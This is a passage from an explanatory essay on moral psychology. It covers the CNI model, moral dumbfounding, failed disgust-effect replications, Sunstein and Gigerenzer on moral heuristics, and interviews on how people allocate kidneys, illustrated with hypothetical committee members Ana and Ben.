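Gawronski and Ng combined the CNI studies of psychopathy and found that people with higher psychopathy scores were less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −.45). They were also slightly less sensitive to consequences (−.15) and had a weaker preference for inaction (−.16). If people high in psychopathy accepted sacrifices out of concern for the greater good, they should have been more sensitive to consequences than other people.

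Careless answers could produce some of the same pattern. They reduce C and N, and also I when it is above .50. Careless people may also get higher psychopathy scores, because most people firmly disagree with statements such as "For me, what's right is whatever I can get away with", and random answers move the score towards the middle of the scale. In Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's earlier paper, *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, people who scored higher on psychopathy did spend less time on the task. The researchers had excluded people who were unusually fast or failed simple comprehension questions, but that would not remove every inattentive person.

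Carelessness is less likely to explain why people with lower N scores cheated more in two studies that Gawronski and Ng describe. Participants predicted 70 simulated coin tosses and reported their own successes, so they could lie to win money for themselves or for a charity. Random reporting would give about 35 successes out of 70, which would not look like cheating. The N score therefore seems to measure something about people's moral behaviour beyond how carefully they fill in a survey. The C score did not predict lying for charity, although the researchers had expected it to.

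### Objections to the CNI model

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) argues that a preference for inaction is often a form of deontological judgment rather than an alternative to it. Many deontologists hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who follows the rule "first, do no harm" may refuse to act whenever both options are harmful, and the model would count this as a general preference for inaction.

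Gawronski and Ng accept that both N and I can reflect deontological principles, but they have a good reason to measure them separately. When researchers ask people what they would do, rather than what is acceptable, N is lower and I is higher. In process dissociation, these changes would tend to cancel out within D. Still, if Baron and Goodwin are right about the rule, a low N score doesn't show that a person lacks moral principles.

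Baron and Goodwin also doubt that researchers can reverse action and inaction while keeping everything else the same. In one dilemma, a surgeon can kill a patient for his organs, and in the reversed version, the surgeon can stop a colleague from doing so. The norm against killing is surely stronger than the norm that requires people to stop others from killing. Interfering also has consequences, such as angering the colleague or undermining lines of authority. Yet the CNI model uses the same N for both of these versions and the same C for all four versions of the dilemma.

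Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested this assumption by letting participants skip dilemmas when they were undecided. The extra response made it possible to estimate separate values for different versions of a dilemma. In experiments with 486 and 1,040 people, a model with two N parameters and four C parameters fitted better than one that kept N and C constant across versions. However, N was higher when the norm called for action, the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin's argument implies. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that mentioning a chance to stop a plan may make people think something is wrong with it. Although the assumption was faulty, both models led to similar conclusions about psychopathy and gender in these data.

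Gawronski and Ng reply that the skip option may have changed people's answers. Of all skips, 74% were in dilemmas where consequences and norms conflicted, which matter most for telling C and N apart. In their 2026 paper, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer rewrote the dilemmas so that stopping a plan meant only overruling an assistant, and analysed answers that 787 people gave in two sessions a week apart. C and N again varied between versions. This makes it less likely that awkward relations with colleagues caused the earlier result, but the new dilemmas still had a skip option.

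The skips also revealed a problem with how the CNI model represents uncertainty. In the model, people are uncertain only when neither consequences nor norms move them, which should happen equally often in all four versions. But participants skipped more often when consequences and norms conflicted. Ben, who wavers between two patients because he sees the case for each, is uncertain in this way. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer therefore added a state of conflict, which a person may or may not resolve. People who resolve it follow consequences with probability C / (C + N), or 38% of the time if C is .30 and N is .50. The new model fitted the data better than versions of the model without this state.

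Participants may also disagree with researchers about what a dilemma involves. In one dilemma, paying a ransom would save a journalist from beheading but help guerrillas buy weapons. The researchers assumed that a norm required the payment, though many people think it wrong to pay kidnappers. Gawronski and Ng report that a later analysis supported every dilemma in the set except this one, which its authors advised dropping. They also reply that the parameters describe only whether answers conform to a rule, not whether people consciously follow it. This defends the model as a description of behaviour, but someone who cares deeply about consequences could still get a low C score if they expect different consequences from those the researchers had in mind.

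### Reliability and deliberation

The correlations given earlier show that C scores and N scores were much more stable over a month than I scores. One reason may be that only answers on the last branch provide information about I. If someone always followed consequences, the model could not estimate their N or I. High correlations for C and N do not rule out a lot of noise, because people who are careless one month may be just as careless the next.

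The CNI model has no parameter for deliberation, so researchers have to compare the scores of people who deliberate to different degrees. Greene's dual-process theory predicts that deliberation should increase C but not N. When Gawronski and Ng combined the available studies, they found that reflection correlated weakly with both C (.08) and N (.12), and not with I. They regard the result for N as a problem for the theory. However, if people who think harder guess less, C and N would both rise even if deliberation favoured neither.

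Better evidence comes from varying what people think about. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, by Gawronski and Ng, describes three experiments in which participants who had to think about reasons for their choices had higher N scores than those who answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions. The effect did not depend on how long participants took, and C did not reliably change. Less guessing overall should have raised C as well, so thinking about reasons seems to make people more sensitive to norms. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deontological judgments are automatic.

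A high N score still doesn't show that a particular person deliberated, or that they would endorse their answers on reflection. In the 2026 study, participants also judged two invented people who had answered the dilemmas in opposite ways and criticised each other. Those who sided with the utilitarian had lower N scores than those who sided with the deontologist, as one would expect. But when judging the invented people's answers, only 82 of the 787 participants consistently distinguished between harm used as a means and harm as a side effect. When participants answered the dilemmas themselves, this distinction affected the C and N scores of all four groups the researchers had divided them into. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since the victim "will die" in one version and "will highly likely die" in the other. If the rest is real, many people's answers follow a distinction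 that they don't apply when judging someone else's.

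## Is emotion part of a moral judgment or a disturbance of it?

Psychologists call an emotion integral if the case being judged provokes it, such as horror at the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge, and incidental if it comes from elsewhere, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room.

Incidental emotion is easier to classify as an error. If Ana turns down more patients when the committee room smells of drains, she probably wouldn't give the smell as a reason for those decisions. The effect is a bias if the room always smells, and occasion noise if it smells only on some days. Integral emotion is harder to classify. Someone's horror at pushing the man may reflect what they value, or it may be a reaction to features of the case that they would consider unimportant on reflection.

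### Haidt's social intuitionist model

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral reasoning rarely causes moral judgments. On his account, most moral judgments are intuitions, which come with a feeling that something is good or bad. People reason afterwards, more to defend the judgment than to find the truth.

The model has six steps, though a judgment need not involve all of them. Suppose Ben reads that a patient has a conviction for drunk driving.

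- **Intuitive judgment:** Ben immediately feels that the patient doesn't deserve the kidney.
- **Reasoning after the fact:** He looks for arguments to support this view, such as the risk that the patient will neglect his treatment.
- **Reasoned persuasion:** He presents the arguments to Ana. If they change her mind, they do so by giving her a new intuition.
- **Social persuasion:** Ana may move towards Ben's view without hearing any argument, simply because he is a friend.
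- **Reasoned judgment:** Occasionally, Ben reasons his way to a conclusion that overrides his intuition. This happens mainly when the intuition is weak and he has attention to spare.
- **Private reflection:** Ben imagines being the patient and feels sympathy, which gives him a second, competing intuition. He follows the stronger one or uses a rule to choose between them.

Haidt expected the last two steps to be uncommon, except perhaps among philosophers. He offered the model as a plausible description of how people make moral judgments, not as advice on how they should.

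If the model is right, people's stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced their answers. When Ana says she must have mixed up the columns, she may be inventing an explanation. The model also allows for noise in the judgments of someone whose values are steady. Ben's answer could depend on which colleague he spoke to last, or on whether he happened to imagine himself as the patient.

### Judgments without reasons

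Haidt's most famous example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong and mention dangers such as inbreeding, which the story rules out. Some eventually say they can't explain why it was wrong but just know it was. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

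The original evidence was an unpublished study of 31 students, in which an interviewer argued against whatever reasons they gave. The share who considered the act acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. But people who keep their judgment after losing an argument may still have reasons for it.

*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) found that most people did not believe the story. On average, 24 students rated the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer at 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences at 20, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved of the act, and 15 of those 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out this kind of inconsistency, most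 students said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm occurred.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. Only 14 of 53 students both accepted that the act was harmless and believed that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it causes harm. Four of these 14 had disapproved of the act. In follow-up interviews, one changed her judgment, one changed her principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

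In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it produced the judgment. In their example, Pat refuses to go swimming because it is too much effort. When a friend adds that the beach will be crowded, Pat agrees, but the crowd was not why he refused. In their largest study, 502 people took an online survey with no interviewer to put pressure on them, and 88 (18%) chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

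Excluding everyone who endorsed a relevant principle, as Royzman's group had done, left 84 people, nine of whom were dumbfounded. Nine out of 502 is 1.8%, almost the same as one out of 53. McHugh and colleagues preferred to exclude people only if they had also mentioned the principle unprompted and, for harm, applied it consistently to other risky activities such as boxing. That left 345 people, 69 of whom were dumbfounded. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about who counts as having a reason.

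McHugh's group has good evidence that endorsing a principle is too weak a test of whether that principle explains a person's judgment. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, 66 had endorsed a principle that supposedly explained why people condemn it. But the boxing test seems too strict, because a person can object to risking a family relationship for fun without objecting to boxing, where both fighters have accepted the risk.

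Neither side's figures show whether reasoning caused the judgments. *The Emotional Dog* predicts that people will usually find reasons, and someone may have a good reason without being able to put it into words. A more direct test is to interfere with reasoning. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a report by Haidt and Björklund that a distracting task made people more dumbfounded but did not change their judgments. This result fits the idea that people need attention to defend a judgment but not to make it. However, Haidt and Björklund described the experiment only briefly.

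Judgments that people struggle to defend can also be steady. Only 42 of the 502 people changed their verdict on Julie and Mark after reading counterarguments, and seven of those switched between right and wrong. People gave both ratings in one sitting, though, so the ratings are weak evidence of stability over weeks.

### Incidental disgust

If feelings drive moral judgments, an irrelevant feeling might change them. Psychologists have tested this mostly with disgust, because rotting food or a foul smell can cause it even when no one has done wrong. In 2005 Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular ordinary word. Participants judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained the word. Some even condemned Dan, a student who chooses discussion topics that will interest both students and professors, and one wrote that "it just seems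 like he's up to something".

Other researchers induced disgust with a smelly spray, a dirty desk, a bitter drink or a film scene set in a filthy toilet. Many of the early effects were large, but similar experiments often produced much smaller ones. The table gives effect sizes that Landy and Goodwin (2015) calculated in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* An effect size of 1 means that the more disgusted group's judgments were, on average, one standard deviation harsher.

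| Method | Early experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A word linked to disgust | 0.53 (45 people, hypnosis) | 0.11 (61 people, conditioning) |
| A foul smell | 0.75 (120 people) | 0.10 (58 people) |
| A disgusting film, after which half the group washed their hands | 0.85 (43 people) | −0.02 (126 people) |

Small studies can produce large published effects even if the true effect is tiny. With 27 people in each group, a difference must be at least 0.55 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true effect were 0.11, a study of that size would have to overestimate it at least fivefold to reach the threshold.

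Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). The average was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. When they corrected the published results for studies that appeared to be missing, the estimate fell to −0.01 (interval −0.12 to 0.10). They used a version of the correction that tends to assume more missing studies, so it may have removed some of a real effect.

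Landy and Goodwin treat even the uncorrected figure of 0.11 as an upper bound, because something other than disgust may contribute to it. Someone who has to work at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that annoyance could make their judgments harsher.

Tastes and smells seemed to have stronger effects than pictures or memories, but this result depended on few studies. The largest effect, 1.16, came from an experiment in which 54 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral. In 2020 Ghelfi and colleagues published a replication with 1,137 people in eleven samples, and found a much smaller effect that could not be distinguished from zero. Johnson and colleagues had already asked people to write about a disgusting memory in two experiments with 1,412 participants in total, and found no reliable effect either. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* concludes that the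 evidence does not support a real effect of disgust or cleanliness.

An effect of 0.11 standard deviations would also be too small to explain much of people's inconsistency. Suppose a dilemma divides people evenly, and everyone is disgusted in one session but not in the next. If disgust shifted everyone's judgment by the same amount, about 4% of people would change sides. In the study that posed sacrificial dilemmas twice, a week apart, 14% changed sides.

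That calculation assumes disgust affects everyone the same way. If it made some people harsher and others more lenient, the average effect could be zero even though individuals became less consistent. Landy and Goodwin mention one small study in which subliminal pictures of disgusted faces had opposite effects on people who were easily disgusted and people who were not. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence against a general bias than against noise. To measure the noise, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly, with and without the smell.

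### Amusement

In 2006 Valdesolo and DeSteno showed 79 people either a comedy sketch or a documentary before asking them about the trolley cases. After the comedy, about a quarter approved of pushing the man, compared with fewer than one in ten after the documentary. Answers to the switch case did not differ reliably between the two groups.

The footbridge result has an effect size of about 0.7, similar to the early disgust effects that later shrank. It also depends on only about a dozen people who approved of pushing, so it could easily be an overestimate. In 2011, Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer found that amusement made people more accepting of such harms, while elevation, the uplifting feeling of witnessing someone's goodness, made them less accepting. If both results are right, the effect of a good mood depends on which pleasant emotion a person feels.

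### What integral emotion responds to

Emotion may be important in moral judgment even though incidental disgust, such as disgust at a bad smell, has only weak effects. People may be good at ignoring the smell while still relying on their anger at cruelty. The studies of patients with brain damage suggest that emotions about the case itself affect verdicts, but they don't show whether those emotions make the verdicts better.

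On one reading, integral emotion carries information about what a person values. In Haidt's summary, the philosopher David Hume similarly argued that we can learn by reasoning that an action will kill many innocent people, but this gives us no motive to avoid it unless we care about them. If so, a model of Ben's morality that left out his feelings would lose part of the signal.

Some experiments fit this reading. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) drew attention to harms that a taboo act could have caused but didn't, and participants then judged the act more harshly. The researchers compare such acts to drunk driving, which is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Disgust at the siblings might reflect a belief that they took a serious risk. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when they had to justify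 a judgment of someone's character rather than of a harmless but offensive act. Their emotion may have been a response to what the act revealed about the person.

But perceived risk doesn't fully explain the link between disgust and condemnation. In one of Stanley and colleagues' experiments, 205 people read a version of the story about cousins. Their ratings of wrongness correlated at .80 with disgust and .61 with perceived risk, while disgust and risk correlated at .66. It follows that disgust and wrongness still correlate at about .67 among people who perceive the same risk, but risk and wrongness correlate at only about .18 among people who are equally disgusted.

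The strong link with disgust may come partly from how people use the word, since they often say they are disgusted when they mean that they disapprove. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Mancini, 2025) describes the debate over whether wrongdoing causes physical disgust as unresolved. Royzman's group found that physical disgust correlated with condemnation of Julie and Mark at only about .30, while doubt that their relationship would survive unharmed correlated with it at .60. Emotion can also result from a moral judgment, which *Emotion and moral judgment* (Avramova and Inbar) describes as the least controversial claim about how the two are related.

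On the other reading, integral emotion responds to features that don't matter morally. Greene takes this view of the footbridge case, where he thinks people react to the physical act of pushing. Stable differences in how easily people feel disgust might also distort their judgments. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022) combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of .23 between how easily people feel disgust and how harshly they judge wrongdoing. However, Landy and Piazza report in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* that sensitivity to many different feelings predicts extreme judgments of many kinds. The correlation may therefore be due less to disgust than to some people reacting strongly in general or favouring the ends of rating scales.

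Emotion could be part of a person's moral judgment in some cases and a disturbance of it in others. Researchers could ask people which features of a case should matter, then vary the features one at a time and record both feelings and verdicts to find out when each applies. If Ben's anger disappeared when he learned that the drunk-driving conviction was a clerical error, the anger would seem to carry information about his values. If it depended on the patient's accent, which he considers irrelevant, it would be a bias by his own standards.

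An emotion about a case can also vary for reasons unrelated to the case. In *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, Christensen and Gomila (2026) reject the opposition between reason and emotion and include the body's biochemical state among the influences on moral judgment. Someone's horror at pushing the man might always express the same value but be stronger on days when they are tired. The horror would then be part of the signal, and its daily fluctuations would be noise.

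## What shortcuts do people use, and are they mistakes?

When people explain a choice between two kidney patients, most describe setting aside some of the facts. A strategy that does this is called a heuristic, and scholars disagree about whether heuristics lead to moral mistakes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), who later co-wrote *Noise*, argues that moral heuristics are pervasive and produce real errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2010) argues in *Moral Satisficing* that simple rules can do as well as complex calculation, and sometimes better. They disagree more about what counts as a mistake than about how people think.

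### Good rules in the wrong place

Sunstein argues that people often replace a hard moral question with an easier one, such as whether somebody has betrayed a trust. The two questions usually have the same answer. People make mistakes when they rely on the easier question in a case where the reasons for using it don't hold.

Sunstein's clearest example concerns airbags. In 2003 Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of one car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the other had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two thirds of people chose the car with the 2% risk. When the extra risk did not come from a safety device, people preferred 1.01% to 2%, so they had understood the numbers. Sunstein attributes the choice to a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust.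 The rule makes sense for babysitters and security guards, but not for airbags, which cannot betray anyone.

Another of Sunstein's examples concerns punishment. In 1993 Baron and Ritov asked people, including a group of judges, to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had caused harm. In one version, a higher penalty would make the company try harder to produce something safe. In the other, it would make the company more likely to stop production, leaving the market with products that were less safe. Most people set the same penalty in both versions. Sunstein thinks they matched the penalty to their outrage and overlooked the penalty's effects.

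Calling the equal penalties an error takes a side in moral theory. A retributivist, who holds that punishment should depend only on the wrong committed, would set equal penalties after any amount of reflection. Sunstein tries to avoid this problem by assuming only that consequences matter to some extent, which most people accept. But someone who accepts this can still think that what the wrongdoer deserves matters more in these cases, or that legislators, not judges, should protect the supply of vaccines. To show that the equal penalties are wrong, Sunstein needs the stronger assumption that consequences should prevail here.

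The airbag choice is easier to call a mistake, because the people who made it presumably wanted to survive. But Sunstein concedes that someone choosing a car for themselves may be expressing a taste rather than a moral judgment, so his most convincing example of a mistake is also the one least related to morality.

### When a simple rule does better

Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic can save effort without losing accuracy, contrary to the common view. His main evidence comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of calculating the best mix of assets, but when he invested for his own retirement, he divided his money equally. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal later found that equal division did better than the calculation, even when the calculation used ten years of stock data. With 50 assets, the calculation would need about 500 years of data to do better than equal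 division.

The calculation does worse because it depends on many estimates, each of which contains random error. Equal division is cruder, but it ignores the data and so avoids these errors. In the equation for mean squared error, equal division has more bias than the calculation but less noise, and here the lower noise outweighs the added bias. Ana's simple rule and Ben's full reading of the files might differ in the same way.

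Gigerenzer's main moral example is organ donation. By his figures, about 28% of Americans and 12% of Germans had signed a donor card, while 99.9% of people in France and Austria counted as potential donors. He doubts that differences in kindness explain the gap. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain it either, since a Dutch campaign that sent 12 million letters to a population of 16 million had practically no effect. He suggests that people in all these countries follow the same rule, which is to stick with the default if there is one. This rule would produce different results because Germans must sign up to become donors, while Austrians are donors unless they opt out.

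An online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein supports this explanation. Americans imagined that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. More than 80% ended up as donors when the default was to be a donor, and about half as many did when the default was not to be one. With no default, a large majority chose to be donors.

The national figures don't show whether people who keep the default are following a rule about defaults or have never thought about donation. The experiment rules out the second possibility, but its participants may have taken the default as a hint about what the state recommended. The figures also count potential donors, not donations, and in many countries with an opt-out system doctors still consult the family.

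Sticking with the default can also be a mistake by people's own standards. In a European survey, 69% of Danes said they would be willing to donate an organ, but only about 4% were potential donors under Denmark's opt-in system, so at least 65% were willing but not registered. Gigerenzer attributes such gaps to a mismatch between the heuristic and its environment, and recommends changing the default. Sunstein could describe the same facts as a rule misfiring outside the conditions that suit it.

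Gigerenzer's and Sunstein's positions are closer than they appear. Gigerenzer (2008), in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?*, says that heuristics explain behaviour and "are not normative ideals". Sunstein accepts that people who tried to weigh everything afresh in each case might make more moral mistakes, especially when their own interests were at stake.

The investment result is harder to apply to ethics. *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* (Sunstein, 2008), a reply to Gigerenzer, objects that treating moral problems as arithmetic problems is contentious. Investors can compare their returns, but nobody can show that one person allocates kidneys better than another without first deciding what a good allocation would achieve.

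### Twenty people explain their choices

Between January and July 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed their 20 participants about how they would allocate kidneys. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee to help write new rules, and first said which facts about a patient should count. They then compared three pairs of patients while thinking aloud.

One pair was different for each person. It set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other and kept everything else equal. The other two pairs, which everyone saw, came from the comparisons that had produced unstable answers in Boerstler and colleagues' studies:

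- In the five-year pair, Patient A would gain five more years of life than Patient B, had two dependents where B had one, and had a healthier weight. Patient B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose A.
- In the ten-year pair, Patient A would gain ten years and had a dependent. Patient B would gain twenty years and had none. Twelve chose A.

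People who cared about the same feature often had different reasons. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering on dialysis, and some as a place in a queue. These reasons lead to different rules. The interviewer had said that patients live for five to ten years on dialysis on average, and a few participants counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Someone who thinks of the list as a queue would have no reason for such a cutoff. Similarly, some participants cared about past drinking because it suggested that the patient might not look after the new kidney, and others because they thought patients should answer for their choices. Proof that a patient had stopped drinking would address only the first concern.

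The simplest shortcut was to ignore a feature. Most participants ignored work hours, although the patients in both shared pairs differed widely in how much they worked. These participants considered work hours medically irrelevant, or thought it unfair to make a kidney depend on productivity.

Other participants ignored a feature only when the difference was small. One noticed that Patient B in the five-year pair had waited two years longer, decided that two years was not much, and chose Patient A for the extra years of life. The same participant considered whether patients had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two. Having dependents could therefore decide a case only if the other patient had none.

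Some people decided by the most important feature. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. This has the same structure as Ana's rule and resembles Gigerenzer's take-the-best heuristic, which relies on one good reason and ignores the rest. People who decide this way can still reach opposite answers. In the ten-year pair, one participant got stuck, fell back on years of life and chose B. Another thought that the patients' advantages cancelled out and chose A because A had waited longer.

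A few participants counted points for each patient. In the five-year pair, one gave Patient A three points, for dependents, years of life and weight, and gave Patient B two, for work hours and waiting time. This person also thought that dependents and years of life mattered more than the other features, which strengthened the case for A. In the ten-year pair the points were tied, so the same participant decided by the most important feature. A simple count ignores the size of each difference, so one extra year of life earns the same point as twenty.

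Small differences between these strategies can decide who gets the kidney. Suppose Patient A would gain 12 years, has one dependent and has waited seven years, while Patient B would gain 15 years, has three dependents and has waited two years:

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Years of life decide | B, by 15 years to 12 |
| Years of life decide unless the gap is under five years; then waiting time does | A, by seven years to two |
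| One point for each feature | B, by two points to one |
| One point for each feature, with dependents all-or-none | A tie, at one point each |

Half of the participants used a threshold or transformed a feature in some other way. Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining it. One had said work hours should not count, but began to treat them as a sign of quality of life when comparing the patients in the five-year pair. Six were unsure of some of their judgments, and several wanted more information. Keswani and colleagues point out that missing facts can cause inconsistency. If a file does not give the dependents' ages, someone might picture toddlers one day and teenagers the next.

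### How far to trust the explanations

The reasons people gave in the interviews may not be the ones that produced their choices. If Haidt is right, people would offer explanations like these even if they had decided by intuition. Thinking aloud to an interviewer may also have encouraged participants to sound fair and orderly. Each person made only three choices, so the researchers could not check whether someone who claimed to follow a rule would keep to it.

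Participants also had trouble describing their strategies in general terms. After the comparisons, the interviewer showed them five descriptions: going with your gut, choosing the option you would regret least, choosing the one that gives you most satisfaction or pride, using if-then rules with cutoffs, and giving each feature a weight. Most said weighting features matched their approach best. But when asked about the weights, they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. Keswani and colleagues concluded that people's comments on particular patients were more informative than these general descriptions.

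The counts are also rough. Even in a random sample of 20 people, finding ten who used thresholds would be compatible with a true share between about 27% and 73%. This sample was not random. The participants were Americans recruited online, and on average they were quite liberal.

The interviews are better evidence of what people are willing to defend than of how they choose. The participant who counted only whether someone had dependents, and not how many, may have thought of the reason after choosing. But this person had considered the difference between one bereaved child and two, and saw no good way to weigh it.

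### Heuristics that people stand by

The all-or-none rule is a heuristic by Gigerenzer's definition because it ignores the number of dependents. By Sunstein's definition, a heuristic replaces a harder question with an easier one, so whether the rule is a shortcut in that sense depends on what the participant was trying to judge. If the aim was to spare as many children as possible, asking whether a patient has any dependents is a crude substitute for counting them. If the participant cared about whether any child would lose a parent, the rule leaves out nothing important and is a moral principle in its own right.

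Asking people for their reasons can help distinguish these possibilities. Another participant chose Patient A in the ten-year pair because ten more years could be long enough for a child to reach adulthood, and set aside the ten extra years that Patient B would gain. The participant added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The extra years evidently still mattered to this person, and ignoring them seems to have made a painful choice manageable. Keswani and colleagues interpret it the same way.

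A rule can also have faults that its owner would recognise without adopting anyone else's moral theory. Ana's rule has one, because it switches to waiting time when the gains are within two years of each other. Suppose three patients need a kidney:

| Patient | Years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | 10 | 5 |
| Quinn | 12 | 3 |
| Rosa | 14 | 1 |

Ana prefers Paul to Quinn and Quinn to Rosa, because the gains in each pair differ by no more than two years and she then chooses the patient who has waited longer. But she prefers Rosa to Paul, because Rosa would gain four more years. If only one kidney is available, whichever patient she picks, she prefers one of the others.

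The committee could compare two patients and then compare the winner with the third, but the result would depend on which pair it compared first. If it started with Paul and Quinn, it would choose Rosa. Starting with Quinn and Rosa would lead it to choose Paul, and starting with Paul and Rosa would lead it to choose Quinn. If the order varied from week to week, Ana's decisions would look noisy even though she never misapplied her rule. The participant who ignored a two-year difference in waiting time could have the same problem.

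Gigerenzer might not be troubled by this. He judges a rule by how well it works in its environment, and values consistency only where it serves a purpose. If Ana only ever had to choose between two patients at a time, her rule might serve her well. On a real waiting list, though, the circle would affect who gets a transplant, and she would probably want to fix it.

### Deliberate or automatic, simple or complex

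Researchers often assume that simple strategies are automatic and complex ones deliberate. These are separate distinctions. A strategy is simple when it uses little information and combines it in an easy way, whether or not the person using it is thinking consciously. All four combinations are possible:

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Ana compares years of life, then waiting time if she needs to | Ben weighs everything in both files |
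| Automatic | Someone filling in a form leaves the donor box as it is, without thinking | A teacher senses at once that an apology is insincere, from the pupil's tone, timing and expression |

Gigerenzer's examples of heuristics include both deliberate and automatic ones. Managers at airlines and clothing companies knowingly apply a rule that treats customers as inactive after nine months without a purchase. Baseball players follow a simple rule about where to look when they run to catch a ball, but few could state it. In *Moral Intuition*, Gigerenzer (2023) argues that people also use the heuristics behind moral intuitions for other problems.

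Weber and Ancker (2005), in *Towards a taxonomy of modes of moral decision-making*, raise a related concern about Sunstein's approach. They argue that people who are not reasoning reflectively about consequences can still decide in qualitatively different ways. For example, one person may refuse to cause harm after consulting a professional code, while another may refuse because they recoil from the act in the footbridge dilemma.

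Merging the two distinctions can also mislead experimenters. A strict deadline that disrupts Ben's deliberation might not disrupt Ana's, because she may need only a few seconds to compare two numbers.

### Shortcuts as a good use of limited thought

If Ben spends twenty minutes on each pair of patients and Ana spends two, thirty pairs take Ben ten hours and Ana one. Even if Ben's decisions were slightly better, the committee might do more good by using Ana's rule and spending the other nine hours on something else. In resource-rational accounts, which generalise this idea, the merit of a way of thinking depends on both the quality of its results and the time, attention and memory it uses.

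Sydney Levine and colleagues apply the idea to morality in a theory they call resource-rational contractualism. Contractualists hold that the right arrangement is one that everyone affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Negotiating every decision would take too long, so Levine and colleagues propose that people approximate the agreement with quicker methods, such as following a fixed rule, estimating what each person stands to gain or lose, or imagining how a negotiation would go. If so, utilitarian and deontological answers could both approximate the same agreement, and need not come from rival moralities.

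One participant in the kidney interviews valued time on the waiting list, but thought that a patient with only a year to live should go ahead of someone in less need who had waited ten years. Contractualism could explain this, because patients might well agree in advance to a queue with exceptions for emergencies. The participant would then be following the queue because it usually matches what people would agree to, and departing from it when it does not. The participant could equally have been balancing fairness against need without thinking of an agreement.

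In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) try to measure how much thought a moral problem demands. Breadth is the number of parties a person tells apart plus the number of direct links between them, and depth is the number of steps ahead the person looks. A patient with two children makes three parties and two links, for a breadth of five. Treating the children as a single group reduces this to two parties and one link, for a breadth of three. More breadth or depth takes more effort, so someone with limited time has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

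Kanwal and colleagues define moral regret as the expected loss from using a shortcut instead of reasoning without limits. They calculate it by adding up everyone's welfare at each future step, giving later steps less weight. Suppose each year counts 5% less than the year before. Patient A would live for ten years and produce 1.5 units of welfare a year, including the benefit to a child. Patient B would live for twenty years and produce 1 unit a year.

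| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ten years ahead | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Looking twenty years ahead | 12.0 | 12.8 |

Someone who looks only ten years ahead will choose Patient A, with a regret of about 0.8 units. This shortcut is sensible if the time and effort of looking further would outweigh that regret.

This approach has the same problem that Sunstein faced. The regret depends on the values used in the calculation, so a different figure for the child's benefit could make the mistaken answer correct. Kanwal and colleagues accept this and say they are not arguing for any particular values. There is also no obvious way to include the view that patients should answer for past crimes when adding up future welfare.

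The definitions also don't capture every shortcut from the interviews. In the mathematics, grouping two children means only that any action must treat them alike, and the calculation still counts the welfare of both. But the participant who treated dependents as all-or-none considered only whether there were any, ignoring the number.

Kanwal and colleagues use their framework to explain why people with the same values can disagree. In the example above, a committee member who looks ten years ahead will choose a different patient from one who looks twenty years ahead. Similarly, Ben might look ten years ahead on Monday and twenty on Thursday, and so contradict himself even though his values haven't changed. A researcher could test this by telling him how far ahead to look and seeing whether his answers became more consistent.

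## When people change their answer, have they changed their mind?

In March, Ana gives a kidney to a patient who would gain fifteen years of life rather than to one who would gain eleven and has waited longer. In April, given the same comparison, she chooses the other patient. Perhaps she misread the file again. Or she may have spent a day on a dialysis ward in between and decided that waiting time should settle any case where the gains differ by up to five years, instead of two. If her rule has changed, the contradiction is not noise, and averaging her answers from the two months would describe neither rule.

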